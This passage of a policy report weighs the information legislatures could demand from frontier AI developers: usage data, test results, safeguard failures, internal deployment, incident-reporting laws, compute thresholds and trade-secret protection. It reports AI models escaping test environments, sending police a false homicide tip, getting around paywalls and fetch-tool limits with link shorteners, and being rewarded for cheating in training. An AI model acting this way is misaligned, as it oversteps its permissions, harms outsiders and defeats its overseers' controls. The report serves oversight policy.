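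| Research model inside its developer | The developer's chosen statistics, and redacted outside reviews | From the developer: nearly everything else, including what the model works on and how well staff supervise it |

A frontier developer may have nothing useful to add about the acne prescriber, even if Nolla's product runs on its model. The physicians' corrections would be the best evidence, and Utah could make Nolla report them as a condition of the pilot. For the research model, no hospital, employer or customer has separate records to check the developer's account against.

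### Can a list of uses keep up?

Critics of lists have two good arguments. Lists become outdated, as the therapy and companion chatbots show, and a customer can switch a general-purpose model from a harmless use to a listed one by typing a different request. Schwab and colleagues add that a model's capabilities come from its training and carry over to every product built on it, so no single use reveals them all.

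On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that address general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing suggests otherwise. A business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

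The European Union then requires the original provider to help that business with documentation and technical access, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives general-purpose providers a reason to exclude high-risk uses, and a customer who ignores the exclusion could have to meet all of the duties without that help. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

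Thresholds based on training computation, the main alternative to regulating by use, also go out of date. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that year that laws tied to such thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models, would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their systems. Anthropic now says much the same about California's threshold. Uses change more slowly. People will keep applying for jobs and loans whichever model reads the application, and a small employer can tell whether it is using AI to hire without knowing how the model was trained.

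This reply is convincing for decisions about people, where the person affected, the deployer and often the regulator are easy to identify. It is much less convincing for agents that attack outsiders or for research inside a developer, because the danger there depends on what the model can do and how well the company controls it. A state group studying those cases would do better to start with capability and internal deployment, and to spend its limited time on the facts it would need from developers.

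## What frontier developers would be asked to supply

Most of what an advisory group could usefully ask a frontier developer for falls into six kinds of information.

| Information | Question it helps to answer | Form in which it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Use by sector and task | Which deployment areas matter most? | Usage logs and customer records |
| Capability and safety test results | What can a model do, and how does it behave? | System cards, risk reports, and the scores and transcripts behind them |
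| Safeguards and their failures | Do the company's protections work? | Monitoring alerts, engineering reviews, and notes on what staff did about them |
| Internal deployment | What are models doing before the public can use them? | Staff usage figures, agent logs and internal risk assessments |
| Incidents and near misses | What has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong? | Transcripts, investigation reports and notices to the people affected |
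| Training compute | Which models does a law cover? | Counts of the arithmetic operations in each training run |

Some of this already reaches a government office. On other points, even the developer's own records are incomplete.

### Use by sector and task

A group choosing between deployment areas would want usage figures first, and a frontier developer is only a moderately good source of them. It can sort conversations by subject. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, matches samples of Claude conversations to job tasks in a US government database. Anthropic could probably estimate how often people ask Claude to compare job applicants, but it normally cannot tell whether an employer followed the answer. Whether Colorado's new law applies depends on what the employer did with the answer, because the law covers technology that materially influences a decision.

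Requests that come through a software vendor's account may also give no sign of which hospital or bank is using the product.

No frontier AI law in the United States gives officials regular figures on actual use. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release the model. Companies publish usage studies voluntarily and choose the categories themselves. A category such as "business and finance" could include both a student's spreadsheet and a bank's loan decisions. A state group would do better to ask for estimates in the categories its own law uses, such as the seven domains in Colorado's law.

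### Capability and safety tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as break into a network, when someone tries to get the most out of it. A safety test measures how the model behaves, for example whether it stays within its instructions. Legislators need the results of both, because a very capable model may behave well in nearly every safety test and still be dangerous if someone steals it.

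Developers publish many of these results in system cards, and Anthropic also issues risk reports every three to six months. These documents can be quite frank. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described it as apparently the company's best-aligned model so far, but added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task. A legislator who read that could have asked what the model would do if someone else's security measures kept it from finishing a task.

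Some governments get information about AI models that the public does not. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models. Neither arrangement entitles a state legislature to the results.

It is often unclear whether a company ran a test. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

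A working group also needs to know the conditions of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The rate is alarming, but ordinary customers should not expect the same rate. It is more relevant to deciding who may use a model without those safeguards.

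### Safeguards and their failures

Accounts of failures are more useful to a legislature than lists of safeguards, which companies are usually happy to provide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's failures in unusual detail. After Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests, the company concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Tests run by outside organisations were the largest gap.

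Anthropic then built an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, none of which led to a break-in outside the test environment.

The company also found problems in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

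Anthropic could have complied with a law that only required automated monitoring while its staff kept overruling the alerts. A better requirement would cover what happens after an alert, including who may dismiss it and whether anyone checks those dismissals.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice report to the AI Office on each covered model's risks and safeguards. American legislators mostly have to rely on what companies publish. No one, including the developer, knows about failures that no monitor detected, but a working group can ask what share of activity the company monitors and which customers receive a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's partners with access to Mythos 5, for example, use it without the cyber safeguards.

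### Internal deployment

Kaplan's charts of December 2026 include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a general measure of capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A legislator who had read every system card would still have been studying a weaker model than the company's best. The scores do not show how many staff were using the November model, or for what.

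Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries describe the company's conclusions and cover only catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has proposed placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to its own risk teams', report incidents, and track measures such as the share of research that AI performs. If this happens, a working group could question the evaluators as well as the company.

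Some of the evidence developers hold is hard to interpret, so more data would not settle every question. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A working group of generalists would need someone to explain the same material.

### Incidents, near misses and the four reporting regimes

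A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so they can reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt. But the main reporting rules for frontier models mostly cover serious harm.

AEI says the laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, but New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. The table compares them with the EU's Code of Practice and relies mainly on CSIS's analysis, which goes up to June 2026.

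| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Voluntary way of meeting duties in the AI Act |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Scope shared with California | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, with redactions | As in California | As in California | Companies publish it, sometimes only in summary |
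| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether any took place | Disclose whether any took place | Required | Required, unless the model is similar to a safe one or no suitable evaluator is available |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
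| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | State authorities | AI Office |

New York's 72 hours looks much stricter than California's 15 days, but the definition of an incident makes more difference than the deadline. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
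2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Only the fourth item covers events in which nobody has been hurt. If a thief copied a model's weights and no one was injured as a result, the developer would have no duty under the first item to report the theft. The EU defines serious incidents more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

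California's legislators will not normally see the individual reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give them and the governor an anonymised, combined summary each year. The summary may show that incidents are increasing, but it probably won't show whether the definition of an incident is too narrow, because events outside the definition aren't counted. Ziosi lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the tasks California still faces.

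### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test at Anthropic. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the site had given no description. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

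The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter therefore caught the false tip, which Anthropic's safeguards should have done. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives October 7 as the date Anthropic told the police, which was 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

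Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

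Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and called the real-world impact minimal.

Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company first reviewed cybersecurity tests, then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and then looked for less serious events. The search was still going on in October. Rijo adds that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. Legislators therefore know that these things happened but not how common they are. AISI's figure of nine in 43 has limits, but it does include a total.

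Would any reporting rule have caught the false tip?

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the deception was aimed at the police, not the developer |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Almost certainly not | They share California's definitions |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | The tip caused no serious harm; the server break-in comes closer |
| Loss-of-control reporting, as in Newsom's September 2026 order | Perhaps | Claude did something nobody wanted, but its instructions had not forbidden it |
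| A duty to report any test that affects an outsider who did not agree to take part | Yes | It would not depend on the harm done or on the wording of the instructions |

The state laws also apply only to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Haiku 4.5 was probably well below that threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models.

The last rule in the table doesn't exist yet, and it could produce many trivial reports. Bommasani and colleagues warned California that a broad definition would bury the important ones. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to tell the affected person or agency promptly and to send the state a quarterly list of minor events. The police would then have heard directly from the developer, without an official having to read every report.

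Even this rule would have had a limited effect on the delay, because a deadline such as California's starts when the developer discovers the event. Fortune's account gives the dates when Claude sent the tip and when Anthropic told the police, but not when Anthropic found the tip. If staff found it on or after September 22, the company would have met a 15-day deadline while still telling the police almost three months late. To shorten the whole delay, a rule would also have to require companies to review transcripts of internet-connected tests within a set time.

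### Training compute and the 10²⁶ threshold

Training compute is the easiest of the six to state, since it is one number for each model, but few outsiders receive it. A provider in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 has no equivalent, so each company works out for itself whether a model is covered. Outsiders rely on estimates. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS.

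Kaplan's December article confirmed that most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold, many of them well below it, so this was more than a gap in the estimates. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures already include reinforcement learning, so counting it, as SB 53 requires, would not push these models over the threshold.

Kaplan's statement that "most" models were below the threshold left open the possibility that some were above it. A commenter replied to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could both be above it. If either is, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework as a large frontier developer, but its duties to report on new models and incidents would not extend to the models below the threshold. Kaplan did not identify those models, so a California official still could not say which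 Claude models the law covers.

The threshold fails partly because it counts the operations that went into a particular model but not the experiments through which the company learned to train it efficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of computing power on such experiments. It also notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

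A fixed compute threshold can go out of date quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability takes *C* operations to train today, and better methods cut that number by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*k*ᵗ. If *C* is 4 × 10²⁶ and *k* is 2, the number falls to California's threshold of 10²⁶ in two years, and after that a developer can train a model with the ability without the law applying to it. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would delay this by log 10 / log *k* years, which is 3.3 years if *k* is 2 and 2.1 years if *k* is 3. These values of *k* are only illustrations, but with any value above 1 the number eventually falls below a fixed threshold.

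Lowering the number also has a drawback, because a law set at 10²⁵ would cover models that are now well behind the frontier, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary regulation on relatively harmless models.

Legislators have tried or considered several other tests:

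- The EU's power to designate smaller models is flexible, but it leaves companies less certain whether the rules apply to them.
- An earlier version of SB 53 told the Attorney General to propose a response if smaller developers became dangerous, but left it to the Legislature to bring them under the law. That would have been slower, and the clause did not survive.
- A Michigan bill combines spending of more than $5 million on a model with more than $100 million on all of a developer's models over 12 months. The second figure comes closer to measuring what the company has learned.
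- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss at all.

SB 53 uses one number to determine both which companies it covers and which models their duties apply to. The best fix is probably to separate the two. The law could select companies by their total spending or total computing power, because these are hard to hide and change slowly. The duties would then apply to each company's most capable models, however little computing power went into them. Someone would have to decide which models are the most capable, so the law would depend more on test results.

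backslashN argued that the statement is also bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers may need less computing than those plans assume.

### A sample request

A working group could send the ten questions below to every large frontier developer, after agreeing how it will protect the answers. The answers should all cover the same period, such as the past 12 months, and give totals as well as examples. Answering question 5 could require an enormous search, so the group should accept what a company has already found, provided the company explains how much it has searched.

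| Question to the developer | Decision for the legislature |
|---|---|
| 1. How much use of your models do you estimate is in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care, education and government services, and how did you classify it? | Which deployment areas to regulate first, and whether to question deployers instead |
| 2. How many operations did it take to train each model you now use or sell, including unreleased ones, and how much computing went into experiments? | Whether to keep, lower or replace the 10²⁶ threshold |
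| 3. What were the results of your tests for biological, cyber and AI research capabilities, including unpublished tests, and were safeguards on or off? | Whether to require particular tests before release |
| 4. Which outside organisations tested each model, for how long, and what did you not let them see? | Whether to require audits, as Illinois does, and what access auditors need |
| 5. How often did your models affect people or systems outside the company without their agreement, out of how many runs? Give the dates of each event, its discovery and your notice to those affected. | How to define a reportable incident, when the deadline starts, and whom to notify |
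| 6. How many of those events took place in tests or products run by someone else, and who noticed first? | Whether evaluators and deployers should also have to report |
| 7. What share of your agents' activity do you monitor live, review later or never review? | Whether to set a minimum standard for monitoring |
| 8. Which safeguards failed, how long did each failure last, and had staff dismissed an earlier warning? | Whether companies can go on writing their own safety standards |
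| 9. What is the most capable model you use but have not released, how long have you used it, and who can use it? | Whether legal duties should begin with internal use instead of release |
| 10. How much of your AI research do models carry out without a person approving each step, and how has that changed? | Whether to limit recursive self-improvement, and what regular reports a limit would need |

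## How information reaches the group and how secrets are protected

A developer could answer some of the ten questions in an open letter. Before answering others, such as how much computing went into an unreleased model, its lawyers would want to know who will read the answer and whether a competitor could get it. Both depend largely on the route taken by a submission, which here means any information a developer gives to an advisory body. The table lists the main routes, roughly from least to most compulsory.

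| Route | What the developer has to do | Who normally sees the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Nothing | Everyone | Companies send arguments more than facts |
| Invited written evidence | Nothing, though people notice a refusal | Usually everyone | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Testimony | Usually nothing, unless the committee can issue a subpoena | Everyone, if the session is open | The witness may not know the answer |
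| Confidential briefing | Nothing | Whoever is in the room | Legislators cannot cite what they heard |
| Report to an agency, which sends legislators a summary | Report what the statute requires | The agency sees the report; legislators see the summary | Much of the detail disappears |
| Subpoena | Appear, or hand over the documents | The committee, which may publish them | It is slow, and the company may go to court |

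Legislators can hear testimony without waiting for a bill by holding an informational hearing, where members learn about a subject but don't vote. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) is a staff paper for one such hearing in California, held on May 27, 2025, the day before the Senate passed its early version of SB 53. The paper explains that automated decision systems are fairly simple prediction tools and that they fail in different ways from frontier models.

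Few working groups can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, but many legislative committees can. During California's electricity crisis in 2001, a state Senate committee subpoenaed power companies' records. It voted to hold Enron in contempt for not producing them, and Enron sued.

A committee also has to know roughly which documents it wants, so it could not have demanded the records of Claude's January break-in before Anthropic noticed it. Subpoena power is probably most useful when a committee doesn't have to use it, because it gives a company more reason to answer a voluntary request.

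### California's input form

The California Department of Technology used public comment for its first review of SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Anyone could comment through an online form, as an individual or for an organisation. The form had a box for each definition and one for anything else. The department said it would review only input that arrived through the form before June 1, 2026.

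SB 53 requires the department to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will apply to it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
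- whether someone other than the developer can check the result.

These aims conflict. A computing threshold is simple, and a company can tell early whether it will cross the threshold, but outsiders cannot check this. Outsiders with access to the model could check a test of what it can do, but the developer would not know the result before training. SB 53 does not rank the five aims, so the department has to decide which matters most.

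The form was unlikely to supply the facts needed for that decision. Its privacy notice says that "No confidential or proprietary information should be provided", and the department may publish every response under the sender's name. California's first expert panel disclosed less, summarising comments without naming the people who made them. A developer could use the form to argue about the threshold, but could not safely include the unpublished computing figures that would show whether it works.

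Anthropic voluntarily published some of the most relevant facts on December 4, six months after the form closed and four weeks before the recommendations were due. The department can still use them because the statute separately requires it to assess recent evidence. In the next annual round, the department could ask developers to state only whether each model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, or more than 10²⁶. Companies might agree to publish such a broad range.

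### The anonymised summaries under SB 53

The Department of Technology's web page says to send reports of critical safety incidents to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public.

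SB 53 exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them through a records request. It also exempts the summaries that large developers file on the risks of internal deployment, and only staff with a need to know may see those summaries. The office may send an individual incident report to the Legislature, but it must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

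Each year the office must send legislators an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise the same four interests. The summary does not have to cover developers' filings on internal deployment, so legislators may never learn what those filings contain.

Hiding a company's identity will be hard when so few companies file reports. Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above the threshold included only two developers, xAI and OpenAI. If the office wrote that one model had deceived its developer during internal use, reporters would have very few companies to consider. The office could avoid this by leaving out details, but then the summary would do little to help anyone decide whether the law needs changing.

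The office could publish some useful facts that reveal very little about the company, such as the typical time between an event and its discovery, and the share of incidents that someone outside the company noticed first. It could also count the reports it set aside because the event did not meet the legal definition, which would give legislators a first sign of whether the definition is too narrow.

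### A Commons committee questions four developers

In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used most of these routes in five months. The committee has 11 members and examines the work of one government department. It is a permanent committee of legislators, so it has more authority than most working groups.

Under its earlier name, the Business and Trade Committee had trouble reaching even the government's own experts. In July it asked for a meeting with AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models. It complained that the institute took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when members would be away.

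On September 22, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions the companies might face, including whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. All four sent a witness.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's agenda for October 13, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels an hour apart. Critics of the industry, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke first. The four companies followed, and AISI and senior officials came last. Members could put the critics' evidence to the companies straight away. This is a good way to question companies about matters that only insiders know, though at least three of the four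 company witnesses were policy executives and may have known little about particular tests. The committee also met in private for 45 minutes beforehand, which is normal and does not mean it received a confidential briefing.

The inquiry did not begin with a general call for written evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) explains that narrower calls will follow, each with its own questions, and that the inquiry will stay open as individual pieces of work finish. Members approved the first report on November 10, four weeks after the hearing. The committee published it on November 18, along with a call for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

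### What the committee found missing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in UK law and policy. Five are mainly about information:

- AISI has no legal right to see a model;
- nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently;
- companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release;
- they do not have to report incidents;
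- whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other five concern acceptable levels of harm, internal deployment and training, the power to stop a model, releases that cannot be reversed, and liability.

The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that companies take part voluntarily, so they can withhold a new model or not report an incident. AISI also cannot make them act if its assessment of a model differs from theirs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but also warns that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that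 Anthropic had declined to submit one.

None of the ten gaps concerns Parliament's own access to evidence, but the committee soon had trouble getting evidence itself. On November 27, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the company's explanation that the redacted material could help its competitors. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

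Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by December 11. This request is stronger than the first, because White's letter gives a reason for keeping the material from competitors but not from eleven members of Parliament. To justify withholding it from them, Anthropic would have to say that it doesn't trust the committee to keep the material confidential.

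Byrne had slightly more success with the government. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the Prime Minister read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI, which works closely with developers, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham promised to release the letter that afternoon. Parliament thus received AISI's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, much as the public had received METR's main findings.

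### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished training method clearly qualifies. Disclosing how many times a model broke into someone else's network would embarrass the company, but that number usually should not qualify, because a competitor could do little with it.

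Many facts about AI fall between these extremes, and the company usually makes the first decision about what to withhold. SB 53 lets large developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets and certain other interests. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those interests allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A secret can also lose its value, and a company may later choose to disclose it, as Anthropic did with some of its training figures. A group that accepts confidential submissions should therefore ask the company to set an end date for each claim of secrecy, perhaps a year away, and to justify any extension.

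Public-records laws give people a right to see documents the government holds, with exceptions. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court considered what "confidential" means. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had generally treated commercial information as confidential only if there was proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.

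The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the three who disagreed on this point, would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He argued that a company's habit of keeping information secret is not enough reason to withhold it from the public.

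The ruling makes a federal agency's written promise of confidentiality quite valuable to a frontier developer. The company's unpublished test results would probably qualify for protection even if it could not show how a competitor would use them. But the ruling interprets a federal statute, and a state advisory body has to follow its own state's law.

State law can be much less protective. Seattle required Uber and Lyft to file quarterly reports on where their rides began, and promised some protection for them. When someone requested the reports under Washington's Public Records Act, the companies sued to block their release. In *Lyft v. City of Seattle* (2018), the state's Supreme Court held that the companies had to show not only that the reports were trade secrets, but also that disclosure would clearly not be in the public interest and would do substantial and irreparable damage. Washington's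 AI task force had no confidentiality clause of its own, so a developer that volunteered test results might have had to meet the same standard.

In California, a company can claim a trade-secret privilege unless the claim would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. SB 53 exempts the reports it covers from public disclosure outright, so companies don't have to rely on that privilege for them, but the exemption doesn't cover similar information that a company volunteers to a working group.

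### Why an agency may keep secrets better than a legislature

Agency staff can be punished for leaking secrets, but legislators often cannot. Under federal law, executive branch employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing data it had guaranteed by statute to keep confidential.

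Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they do as legislators, and most state constitutions provide something similar. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court later held that neither the senator nor an aide could be prosecuted or questioned about what they did at the meeting. The same immunity would protect a member who read a developer's secret test results at a meeting and placed them in the record.

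A committee can also decide to publish confidential documents it obtains. In 2018 another Commons committee learned that the founder of an app company was visiting London with internal Facebook documents, which a California court had sealed during a lawsuit. Parliament's serjeant at arms, an officer who enforces its orders, went to the founder's hotel. The founder handed over the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages the following month.

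The committee had good reasons, since Mark Zuckerberg had repeatedly refused to testify and the documents showed how Facebook treated users' data. But anyone at a technology company who remembers the case may hesitate to give a Commons committee something in confidence. The committees' power to demand documents also works mainly on people in the UK, because the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 and cannot send an officer abroad.

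Legislatures cannot always protect secrets by closing a meeting. Committees of Congress can take evidence in private, and those on intelligence do so routinely. But California's constitution lets legislative committees close a meeting only for a few purposes, such as personnel matters, the security of the Capitol and advice on lawsuits, and hearing a company's trade secrets is not among them. A developer could brief members individually, but then they could not question it together or hear each other's doubts.

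The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so a competitor cannot use it to demand a committee's files. For most state groups, though, an agency is probably a safer place than the legislature to keep raw documents, provided a statute protects the documents and the agency does not also enforce the law against the company that supplied them.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

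In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in 1976.

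NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report before anyone else sees it, and the FAA does not use reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out some other way. The pilot keeps a stamped receipt as proof of the report.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA around 100,000 reports in a typical year, and have sent roughly two million since 1976. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It issues alerts about urgent hazards and keeps a public database that researchers can search.

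Analysts can call the person who filed a report to ask questions, but only until they remove that person's name. After that, nobody can check the account or investigate the event. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. A legislature could learn from such a system that a hazard exists, and sometimes why, but not how common it is or which company should fix it.

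A similar system would suit minor AI incidents quite well. An engineer who noticed that a test agent had submitted a form on a real website could report it without waiting for the company's lawyers. But an account of an unreleased model's behaviour might point to a single team, whereas an airline crew's report is hard to trace among thousands of flights a day. The receiving body might therefore have to combine several reports before releasing anything.

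SB 53 offers only some of the protections of the aviation reporting system. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law, much as NASA receives aviation safety reports and the FAA enforces aviation rules. But the office may share incident reports with other state agencies, and a company gains no protection from penalties by reporting quickly.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

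After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government wanted to know where power stations, pipelines and other essential systems were vulnerable. Private companies owned most of these systems and feared that what they disclosed would reach terrorists, competitors or people suing them. In 2002 Congress created a category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information to reassure the companies.

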